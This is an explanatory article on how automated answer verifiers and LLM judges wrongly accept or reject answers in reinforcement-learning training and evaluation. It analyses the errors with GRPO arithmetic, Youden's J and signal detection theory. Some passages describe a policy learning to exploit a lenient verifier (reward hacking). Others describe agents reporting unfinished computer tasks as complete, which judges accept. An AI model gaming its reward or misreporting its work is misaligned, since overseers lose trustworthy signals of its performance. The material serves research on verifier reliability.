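# False acceptance and false rejection in automated answer verifiers

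## Answer verifiers and their two kinds of error

An automated answer verifier is a program or a language model that judges whether an answer to a question is correct. AI developers use verifiers in evaluation and training. In evaluation, a verifier marks a model's answers to a benchmark to produce the accuracy figure that the developer publishes. In training, the model being trained, known as the policy, gets a reward of 1 for an answer that the verifier accepts and 0 for one that it rejects, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like the rewarded ones become more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR bases the reward on a check of correctness, whereas developers had until then mostly taken it from a second model that scored answers by learned human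 preferences.

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and in training both errors affect the policy. Research on the problem has grown quickly. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reviews 58 studies that measure such errors, analyse their effects or try to repair them.

### What a verifier does

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a verifier's task as taking a question, a response and a reference answer, and returning 1 if the response agrees with the reference and 0 if it does not. For example, if the question is "What is the slope of the line x = 2y?" and the reference answer is 1/2, a good verifier returns 1 for a response ending in "0.5" and 0 for one ending in "2", which results from inverting the fraction. Some verifiers receive the whole response, including the reasoning, while others receive only the final answer,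 which a small program extracts.

A rule-based checker uses hand-written rules to extract a piece of text, normalise it (for example, by stripping spaces or writing all fractions in one style) and compare the result with the reference (Xin, 2026, *Where the Verifier Fails*). If the reference is "1/2", a checker that compares character strings rejects "0.5", but one that evaluates both expressions as numbers can accept it. More rules help, but somebody has to think of each one. Xin tested two configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker, and both rejected the fraction one half when a full stop followed it.

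The usual verifier for computer programs is a test suite, a set of inputs with the outputs that a correct program should give. The verifier runs the program and accepts it if every test passes. It can therefore accept correct programs that look nothing alike, but Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate or Fate?* that unit tests cover only some of the cases that matter. For example, if the task is to write a program that returns the slope of any line, and the only test is the line x = 2y, a program that always returns 0.5 will pass.

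Model-based verifiers are language models that judge answers. They can handle equivalences that are tedious to write down as rules, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", an example from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Some are general chat models given a prompt, and others have been trained further on labelled verdicts. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict ("0.5 equals one half, so the answer matches"), while a discriminative verifier outputs the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues found that this difference affects how easily a verifier can be fooled.

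All of these verifiers are reference-based, meaning they compare a response with something already known to be correct, whether an answer key or a set of tests. A reference-free verifier has no such reference, so to judge "0.5" it must in effect find the slope itself or check the response's reasoning for mistakes. That is easy for this problem but hard for an olympiad problem, so a model's error rate with a reference is a poor guide to its error rate without one.

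One project may use several kinds of verifier, depending on the form of the answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used exact string matching for one set of factual questions, Math-Verify for mathematics and test cases for code. For trivia, science and medical questions, it used a small language model that received the question, the reference and the predicted answer and had to reply YES or NO. The researchers withheld the policy's reasoning from this model to avoid biasing it.

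### One step of training

Training repeats a short cycle thousands of times. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, describes a run of 10,400 steps. At each step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The researchers used rules to check the final answers to mathematics problems, which the policy had to put in a fixed format such as a box, and test cases to check code.

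What turns the scores into learning is an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A score of 1 means little by itself. If the policy nearly always solves a question, one more success is no news; if it nearly always fails, a success is worth a great deal. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the other answers to the same question instead. For each answer it computes an advantage:

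advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the slope question: "1/2", "0.5", "2" and "−2". An accurate verifier scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right answers get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. The update then makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces everything in an accepted response, including the opening phrase and the layout as well as the step that solved the problem.

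Suppose that all four answers receive the same score. Each reward then equals the group mean, so each advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Such uniform groups are common. If the policy has probability p of scoring 1 on a question, a group of G independent answers is uniform with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For four answers, that is 12.5% when p is 0.5 and about 66% when p is 0.9. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four while training a model on grade-school mathematics, and 69% were uniform (about 55% of all groups were all wrong and 14.5% were all right).

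Some training methods avoid this problem. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. Nie and colleagues stopped subtracting the group mean and gave every accepted answer +1 and every rejected answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. With groups of four, this raised test accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8%. With groups of eight, where uniform groups are rarer, the gap was much smaller (81.7% against 85.8%). Uniform groups thus give no training signal because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which is its standard behaviour and which most research on verifier errors assumes.

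### Counting the errors

A false acceptance, usually called a false positive in papers, is a wrong answer that the verifier marks correct, such as "2" for the slope question. A false rejection, or false negative, is a right answer that the verifier marks incorrect, such as "0.5" under string matching. Both definitions require a standard of correctness separate from the verifier, and the choice of standard is not always obvious. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants sound reasoning as well as a correct result, a correct result reached through faulty steps is also a false acceptance. Most studies assess only the final answer.

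Suppose a policy produces 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which in the table is 20% (140 of 700). The false-rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, which is 5% (15 of 300). Recall is the share of right answers that it accepts, which is 95%, or 100% minus the false-rejection rate. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, which is 67% (285 of 425). About a third of the rewards go to wrong answers, even though the verifier rejects 80% of wrong answers.

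The gap between 20% and a third comes from the mix of answers. Wrong answers outnumber right ones here by more than two to one, so even a modest false acceptance rate lets many of them through. If 700 of the 1,000 answers were right, the same verifier would have a precision of 92%. If only 100 were right, its precision would fall to 35%. Precision therefore depends on the policy and the questions as well as the verifier, and it changes as the policy improves. Accuracy has a similar weakness. A verifier that rejected every answer in the table would be correct 70% of the time but useless as a source of reward.

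Youden's J avoids this. It is 1 minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate, which here gives 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75. J is also the average reward of a right answer (0.95) minus that of a wrong one (0.20). Rad and colleagues use it to summarize a verifier in a single number. At J = 1 the verifier is perfect. At J = 0 it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, as a coin toss or a verifier that accepts everything would. Below 0 it rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. J does not depend on the mix of answers if the two error rates stay constant, but they may change during training.

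The example also shows why a developer cannot judge progress from the training reward alone. The average training reward, which the verifier in use assigns, is 0.425, while the average oracle reward, which a trusted check of the same answers would assign, is 0.30.

### Why the direction of an error matters

J gives both errors equal weight, so it can hide a large difference between verifiers. If the two error rates are swapped, so that the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, J is still 0.75. But the verifier now accepts 240 right answers and 35 wrong ones, and precision rises from 67% to 87%. A verifier's tendency to accept or reject when in doubt is separate from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found an even stronger lean toward rejection in rule-based checkers for mathematics, which had precision above 99% but an average recall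 of only 86%, meaning they rejected about one right answer in seven.

Within a single group, the two errors move the policy in different directions. The table below gives the advantage of each of the four answers to the slope question under an accurate verifier, a string matcher that wrongly rejects "0.5", and a verifier that wrongly accepts "2".

| Answer | Accurate verifier | Rejects "0.5" | Accepts "2" |
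|---|---|---|---|
| "1/2" (right) | +1.00 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| "0.5" (right) | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| "2" (wrong) | −1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| "−2" (wrong) | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

With the string matcher, the update discourages "0.5" exactly as much as it discourages the two wrong answers. With the verifier that accepts "2", the update encourages "2" exactly as much as the two right answers, and it encourages those right answers less than it should.

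Verifier errors have the largest effect in groups where every answer should get the same score. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, correct scoring gives each a zero and produces no update. If the verifier accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of about +3.9, the highest possible in a group of 16, and the others get about −0.26 each. Even with a false-acceptance rate of 1%, roughly 15% of all-wrong groups of this size would contain at least one false acceptance, assuming independent errors. Similarly, when all 16 answers to an easy question are right, a single false rejection gives the rejected answer an advantage of about −3.9.

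False acceptance and false rejection are arithmetically symmetrical, but they create different incentives. A false rejection withholds reward for a correct answer. As long as the verifier accepts some correct answers, answering correctly is still the way to earn reward, and the policy can often recover the lost reward by changing its style, such as writing "1/2" instead of "0.5". False rejections also remove training signal, and the loss can be large. If the verifier rejects every correct answer that the policy can produce to a question, all the rewards in the group are zero and the question drops out of training.

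A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer, so the policy can earn reward without solving the problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty verifiers, points out that the policy can learn to do this from repeated feedback, without any knowledge of the verifier's code, because training samples answers, rewards some of them and then produces more like those. The effect accumulates if the accepted wrong answers share a feature that the policy can reproduce, but not if they have nothing in common. When it accumulates, the training reward can rise while the oracle reward stays flat or falls, which is reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI had seen this happen with learned reward models in large training runs, so it used only rule-based rewards on its reasoning tasks.

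## What makes a verifier lenient or harsh

A verifier might mark 225 wrong answers correct in a batch of 1,000 for any of three reasons. It may be lenient, meaning that it accepts answers on too little evidence. It may be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, in which case it will usually reject many right ones as well. Or the batch may consist almost entirely of wrong answers. A stricter prompt helps a lenient verifier, but if the verifier cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, a stricter prompt reduces false acceptances only by increasing false rejections. If the count is high because almost all the answers were wrong, the verifier may not need fixing.

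### Threshold and discernment

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how readily someone says "yes" from how well they can tell the cases apart. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains it with a memory test. People study 25 faces and later see faces one at a time, answering whether each was in the set. If the test shows only the 25 studied faces, a person who always answers "yes" scores 100%, and so does a person with a superb memory. The test must also include new faces to distinguish these two people. Likewise, a test of a verifier needs both right and wrong answers.

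Under signal detection theory, we assume that a verifier gives each answer an internal score for how correct it looks. Right answers score higher on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong answers look convincing and some right ones look odd. The verifier accepts every answer that scores above a threshold. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint and the verifier is lenient, while a positive c means the verifier is harsh.

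Nobody has to observe the scores to calculate these quantities. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, two acceptance rates are enough. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here H is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and F is its false-acceptance rate. The function z gives the point on the standard bell curve below which a given share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.25) is −0.67. The table applies the formulas to three invented verifiers.

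| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 25% | 0.70 | 2.32 | −0.49 |
| B | 75% | 5% | 0.70 | 2.32 | +0.49 |
| C | 60% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.93 | +0.21 |

A is lenient and B is harsh, but they discern equally well and could be the same model with different prompts. C is slightly harsh, yet it accepts as many wrong answers as A because it discerns poorly. If C's threshold were raised until it accepted only 5% of wrong answers, it would accept about 24% of right ones, compared with 75% for B.

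J measures discernment less cleanly than d′ because it also depends on the threshold, so it can fall when only the threshold has moved. A verifier with the same d′ as A and B would have a J of 0.75 with a neutral threshold but only 0.55 with c at −1.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the formulas' assumption of equal widths, which is often doubtful, cannot be tested with yes-or-no verdicts alone. Testing it requires graded ratings, such as the probability that a model-based verifier assigns to the verdict "correct". The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. If a string matcher accepts none of 200 wrong answers, its false acceptance rate needs a small adjustment, such as counting half an acceptance (0.25%).

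Stanislaw and Todorov also cite research in which a judge's definition of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Prompts seem to have a similar effect on language models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers. All 60 were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, and they agreed unanimously on 429 question-answer pairs. Yet the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long and detailed one. Disagreement was high on ambiguous items, where two designs that differed only in the underlying model gave different verdicts 36.5% of the time. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since moving a threshold changes the verdict only on answers that score close to it.

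In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), researchers deliberately shifted the threshold of safety judges by replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and at least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe".

Other settings can change more than the criterion. Cacioli (2026, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*) tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, works like a threshold. Across 168,000 trials with three models, temperature shifted the criterion but also increased discriminability. A developer who changes such a setting to make a verifier stricter should remeasure both acceptance rates.

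### How the mix of answers hides the lean

The next table shows how many errors A and B would make in two batches of 1,000 answers, one from a weak policy and one from a strong policy.

| Right answers in batch | Verifier | False rejections | False acceptances | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A (lenient) | 5 | 225 | 77% |
| 100 | B (harsh) | 25 | 45 | 93% |
| 900 | A (lenient) | 45 | 25 | 93% |
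| 900 | B (harsh) | 225 | 5 | 77% |

B is harsh, but with the weak policy, 64% of its errors are false acceptances. With the strong policy, 64% of A's errors are false rejections, although A is lenient. An auditor who only counted each kind of error would therefore conclude that B is lenient and A is harsh. To tell whether a verifier is lenient or harsh, the auditor needs its false acceptance rate and false rejection rate rather than the share of its errors that are false acceptances.

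The same confusion can arise within a single training run. If the policy improves from 10% to 90% correct while A's error rates stay the same, A's mistakes change from nearly all false acceptances to mostly false rejections.

Accuracy is misleading for the same reason, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. Two judges had to flag safety violations, which made up 8.3% of a labelled set of 1,000 responses. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). By the formulas above, the two have similar discernment (d′ of about 1.75 for the first and 1.6 for the second) and differ mainly in their thresholds (c of about 0.2 and 0.6).

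Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges whose task was to rank five models, selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. This supports using J to choose a judge for comparing models.

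### A judge that sometimes guesses

In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues proposed a simpler way to measure leniency. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, other language models judged the responses against reference answers, and the researchers compared those verdicts with human ones. They then described each judge with two probabilities. With probability P_c, the judge applies the criteria and reaches the right verdict. Otherwise it in effect guesses, marking the response correct with probability P_+ whatever the response is. Thakur and colleagues call P_+ the leniency bias.

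A judge of this kind can accept a right answer either by applying the criteria or by a lucky flip, but it can accept a wrong answer only by a flip:

H = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

F = (1 − P_c) × P_+

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives P_c = H − F, which is Youden's J. Substituting this into the second equation gives P_+ = F / (1 − J). P_+ is 0.25 / 0.30, or 0.83, for A and 0.05 / 0.30, or 0.17, for B. Because 1 − J is the sum of the two error rates, P_+ is also the share of errors that would be false acceptances in a batch with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This is the auditor's count from the previous section with the effect of the base rate removed. P_+ was well above 0.5 for most of the judges in the study.

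Memory researchers were already using these equations. *‘Forget me (not)?’*, a study of deliberate forgetting, reports the same two quantities for its participants. The participants' bias was 0.34 to 0.38, so when unsure they tended to say they had not seen an item.

The guessing model and signal detection theory agree that A and B are equally discerning but lean in opposite directions. They can disagree about other pairs. Wixted describes one person who recognises 84% of old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of new ones, and another whose figures are 98% and 50%. Under signal detection theory, both have a d′ of about 2, and the second person just has a much lower threshold. Under the guessing model, the second person has a worse memory, because their P_c is 0.48 compared with 0.68 for the first.

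A single pair of rates cannot show which account is right. A researcher would have to run the verifier at several thresholds and see whether J stays constant, as the guessing model predicts, or peaks in the middle. There are two reasons to doubt the guessing model. A language model's probability for a verdict is a matter of degree, and the errors in Thakur and colleagues' study clustered on particular kinds of answer, which independent random guesses would not produce. P_+ is still a useful summary of whether a judge tends to be lenient or harsh, though it is weaker as an account of how the judge works.

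### Correcting a judged score

A developer who knows a verifier's two error rates can work back from the share of answers it accepts to the share that are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. Let θ be the true share of right answers and p the share that the verifier accepts. The accepted answers include a fraction H of the right ones and a fraction F of the wrong ones:

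p = H × θ + F × (1 − θ) = F + J × θ

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p − F) / J

Suppose A accepts 600 of 1,000 answers. Its corrected score is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.70, or 50%. B would accept about 400 of the same answers, for a corrected score of (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.70, also 50%. The 20-point gap between the raw scores comes entirely from the threshold.

Lee and colleagues show that a verifier's raw score is too high when a model's true accuracy is below a certain point and too low when it is above. This point is F divided by the sum of the two error rates, the same expression as P_+, so it is 83% for A and 17% for B. Even a lenient verifier like A can therefore underrate a strong model. If the model is right 95% of the time, A will report 91.5% on average, because there are few wrong answers to accept and many right ones to reject. Collot and colleagues point out that a judge also shrinks differences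 between models, multiplying each true difference by J, so a 10-point improvement appears as 7 points under either A or B.

The correction adds uncertainty because the developer must estimate the error rates from answers that people have labelled. If the labelled set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and A accepts 600 out of 1,000 answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 58%. The usual interval around the raw score, 57% to 63%, is narrower but misses the true value of 50%.

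The labelled set can have a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test batch. Lee and colleagues show that this is an advantage over several other corrections, including the standard form of prediction-powered inference, a popular method that adjusts the raw score by the average error in the labelled set. But the verifier's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates must be the same in both sets. If the test batch contains longer answers, or a more persuasive kind of mistake, those rates may change. An impossible result sometimes reveals such a change. If A accepted only 20% of a large batch, the formula would return −7%, probably because A's false-acceptance rate on that batch is below 25%.

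In training, the same formula can estimate the average oracle reward from the average training reward, but it cannot correct the rewards of individual answers. About 125 of the 600 answers that A accepted are wrong, and the formula does not identify which ones.

### What counts as truly correct

These calculations assume that somebody has already sorted the answers into right and wrong. This is easy for most answers, but verifiers often disagree on the ones that are hard to sort, so the standard used to sort them can change how lenient or harsh a verifier appears.

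How lenient a verifier appears depends on whether a response needs sound reasoning as well as a correct final answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of model-based judges, meaning that they may ignore logical errors in the steps and look only at the final result. Ignoring the steps is correct behavior for a verifier whose job is to check final answers. Suppose such a verifier makes no mistakes about final answers and checks 1,000 responses, of which 300 end correctly, 30 of them through invalid reasoning. Its false-acceptance rate is zero if only the final answer counts, but about 4% (30 of 730 wrong responses) if the reasoning must also be sound. The second figure would be higher for true-or-false questions, where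 a policy that guesses is right half the time.

Incomplete reference answers cause errors in both directions. If the question is to solve x² = 4 and the answer key has only "2", a verifier that follows the key will reject the correct answer "2 and −2" and accept the incomplete answer "2". Both verdicts are correct if the verifier's task is to check agreement with the reference, as Li and colleagues define it, but mathematically the first is a false rejection and the second a false acceptance. One of the prompts that Thakur and colleagues tested explicitly ties the verdict to the key by telling the judge not to count a match if recognising it would require knowledge of the world. Such a rule makes verdicts more predictable, but a right answer may then fail because the key omits the form it is written in. For training, truth is a better standard than agreement with the key, because the developer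 wants the policy to solve the problem, not reproduce gaps in the key.

Whether a near miss is correct depends on how much error the question allows. Suppose the reference value is 9.81 and the response is 9.8, a difference of about 0.1%. If the question permits an error of 1%, rejecting the response is a false rejection, but if it requires three significant figures, accepting the response is a false acceptance. This tolerance is part of the standard and determines which answers are correct, while the verifier's threshold determines how strong the evidence must be before it accepts an answer. A verifier can apply a generous tolerance harshly, for example by rejecting every response whose units it cannot parse. The safety experiment changed the standard, since a lenient rubric counts more conduct as safe, so a changed verdict there was not necessarily an error.

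If a question states no tolerance, whoever writes the grading guidelines has to choose one. Thakur and colleagues told their human graders to mark under-specified answers wrong, such as "December" when the reference is "December 20", but to accept harmless extra detail, such as "December 20, in Paris". The model-based judges often accepted under-specified answers. GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected only 33.9% of them, compared with 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing. For Llama-3 70B, the figures were 23.3% and 96.6%. One under-specified answer listed the Tudor monarchs but gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. Plenty of teachers would accept that, so some of the leniency in the study reflects a disagreement about the standard and would disappear under a looser guideline.

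The effect can be large enough to reverse a verifier's lean. Suppose that a verifier grades 1,000 answers and accepts 285 of the 300 that are fully right, 40 of the 50 that are under-specified and 35 of the 650 that are plainly wrong. If under-specified answers count as wrong, the false-acceptance rate is 10.7%, the false-rejection rate is 5% and c is −0.20 (lenient). If they count as right, the rates become 5.4% and 7.1%, and c becomes +0.07 (very slightly harsh). Two studies with different guidelines could report opposite leans for the same verifier from the same verdicts.

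## Which way model-based verifiers err

In most studies that measure both errors, language models used as verifiers accept wrong answers at a higher rate than they reject right ones. Rule-based checkers mostly err the other way. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion about language models in their survey, citing one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. They add that there are exceptions. In at least one, the same model leans toward false acceptance under one setting and false rejection under another.

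### Judges that accept almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the most lopsided figures. Language models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students to help each student find the mistake, and 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, a repaired version, the test results and the comments, but had no reference comment to compare them with.

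Human experts provided the ground-truth labels for comments written by six of the models. Of nearly 6,000 comments, 453 (about 7.5%) were invalid. Most of these gave incorrect advice, and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, which would mislead the student. Jain and colleagues call this pattern of errors "agreeableness bias", without implying a particular cause. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected the most invalid comments (53.5%) but also accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%).

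Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The table gives what each judge would score on a set where 7.5% of the comments are invalid. The "typical" row uses the round figures of 96% and 25%, and the last row is a voting rule discussed below.

| Judge | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0 |
| Typical judge | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 0.21 |
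| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 0.37 |
| Minority veto | 95.5% | 30.9% | 90.7% | 0.26 |

A program that always printed "valid" would score better than all the judges. The judge that catches the most bad comments ranks last by a wide margin because it also rejects 16% of the good comments, of which there are very many.

Counting errors by kind would also mislead, because it would understate how strongly the typical judge leans toward acceptance. In a batch of 1,000 comments, that judge makes about 56 false acceptances and 37 false rejections. False acceptances are only 60% of its errors, even though it accepts 75% of invalid comments and rejects 4% of valid ones.

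It is less clear that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better judge. Its J is higher, but the signal detection formulas give it a d′ of about 1.1, the same as a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. By that measure, it is no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones and is only less willing to accept, with a criterion of about −0.4 compared with −1.2. It is still lenient, since it accepts nearly half of the invalid comments.

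### Why voting helps so little

Majority voting, a common remedy for an unreliable judge, did not correct the leniency of the 14 judges. The majority verdict rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments, far fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro did alone. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges mark it invalid. The veto rejected 30.9% of invalid comments and accepted 95.5% of valid ones.

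The veto was much better than the majority vote at the task the researchers cared about most, estimating what share of a model's comments are valid. Its largest error across the six models was 2.8 percentage points. The majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 after the researchers repaired many verdicts that came back in the wrong format.

Much of this success comes from errors cancelling out. In a batch of 1,000 comments with 75 invalid ones, the veto would wrongly accept about 52 and wrongly reject about 42. Its estimate of 93.5% valid would be close to the true 92.5%, even though it accepted 69% of the invalid comments. That may not matter much for comparing models, but it matters a great deal in training, because a false rejection elsewhere does not undo the reward for a wrong answer.

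More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, so no voting threshold could have caught them, even one that let a single judge veto a comment. The choice of four votes also depended on human labels, as did a more elaborate method that estimated each judge's two acceptance rates and corrected for them. With labels for five of the six models, that method reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, but like the Rogan–Gladen correction, it corrects the average without changing individual verdicts.

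### The lean with a reference answer

Assessing advice on a program is hard, but if that difficulty fully explained the bias, the bias should disappear when the judge has the correct answer and only has to compare. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this kind of judging with 16 small models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two other models answered questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, giving 64,824 answers for each judge to mark. Each judge was instructed to ignore the reasoning and compare the final answer with the reference. A program that tested the two for equivalence determined whether the answer was actually correct.

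When limited to a ten-token verdict, the three best judges agreed with the program on 89% to 90% of answers. Roughly 60% to 65% of their errors were false acceptances but, as in the student-program example, that share depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. The published accuracies of the two answering models imply that about 68% of the answers were right, so the judges had about half as many chances to make a false acceptance as a false rejection. The error share therefore understates how strongly they leaned toward false acceptance. The totals imply that they accepted about 20% to 22% of wrong answers and rejected about 5% to 6% of right ones.

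There is reason to doubt these figures, however. All three judges agreed with the program between 87.8% and 88.0% of the time on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and between 79.3% and 79.6% of the time on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best ending for a passage. Comparing two letters is easy, and it would be odd for three models to fail at it at almost the same rate. Some of the mistakes may be the program's. If it extracted the wrong letter from a correct response, a judge that rightly accepted the response would be recorded as making a false acceptance. Laddha and colleagues concede that the program may misread some answers, though they expect this to affect only a small fraction, mostly in the formatting of mathematics.

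Most of the judges in Thakur and colleagues' trivia study were also lenient, even though they too had reference answers. A reference answer makes the comparison easier, but it does not by itself make the judge neutral.

### Work that is only partly done

Much of the work that lenient judges accept is incomplete. This shows most clearly in computer-use tasks, in which a model operates a browser, phone or desktop to carry out an instruction. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 such runs for *OSReward*, of which 43% succeeded. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Then 27 models that can read images judged whether each run had succeeded, using its last five screenshots and the written record of the agent's actions and reasoning, with no reference run for comparison.

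Over-acceptances outnumbered over-rejections three to one when the researchers pooled the judges, and about two to one for the strongest. Part of this imbalance arises because more runs failed than succeeded, so even a judge with equal error rates on both would make about four over-acceptances for every three over-rejections. Comparing the error rates shows how much of the imbalance comes from the judges.

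| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% |

Averaged over all 27 judges, the false acceptance rate is about 23% and the false rejection rate about 7%, so the judges as a group are plainly lenient. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, has rates that are close to balanced. It makes about 64 false acceptances and 39 false rejections, but those counts alone make it look more lenient than it is.

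Four of the 27 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, lean toward rejection. The strictest rejected 27.0% of successful runs and accepted 7.8% of failed ones. For all judges combined, accepting an incomplete task made up two-thirds of errors. Sun and colleagues write that it is the leading error of every judge, but that cannot be true of the strictest one, whose rates imply about 119 over-rejections and 45 over-acceptances.

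Their experiments suggest that this happens because the judges relied mainly on what the agent had written about its own work. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than when the same judge evaluated the same run twice with some randomness in its output. If an agent fills in a form, fails to save it and then reports that the form is complete, the written record looks much like that of a successful run.

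The bias toward false acceptance was larger on a harder subset of 284 runs, drawn mostly from those on which the human labellers had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 30% of the failed runs in this subset, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5%. The researchers chose these runs partly because the failures looked like successes, so the figures describe the worst cases, not typical ones.

Rubric judges also have trouble with partial success. These judges check an open-ended response against a list of criteria, such as whether medical advice mentions a particular side effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared five such judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models, using a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The judges had a rubric but no reference response.

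| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every row shows more wrongly credited criteria than wrongly denied ones. Gupta and Joshi take this kind of result to mean that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting, which is correct as a count of errors. But although Mahmoud and colleagues call these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, each pair adds up to the judge's total disagreement with the panel, so the figures are shares of all verdicts. Whether they show a lean toward accepting depends on how many criteria the responses actually met. If the responses met 40%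 of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini's two error rates would both be about 17%, and it would have no lean. The same goes for GPT-5. Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, is certainly lenient, because its medical error rates would be equal only if the responses met fewer than 3% of the criteria.

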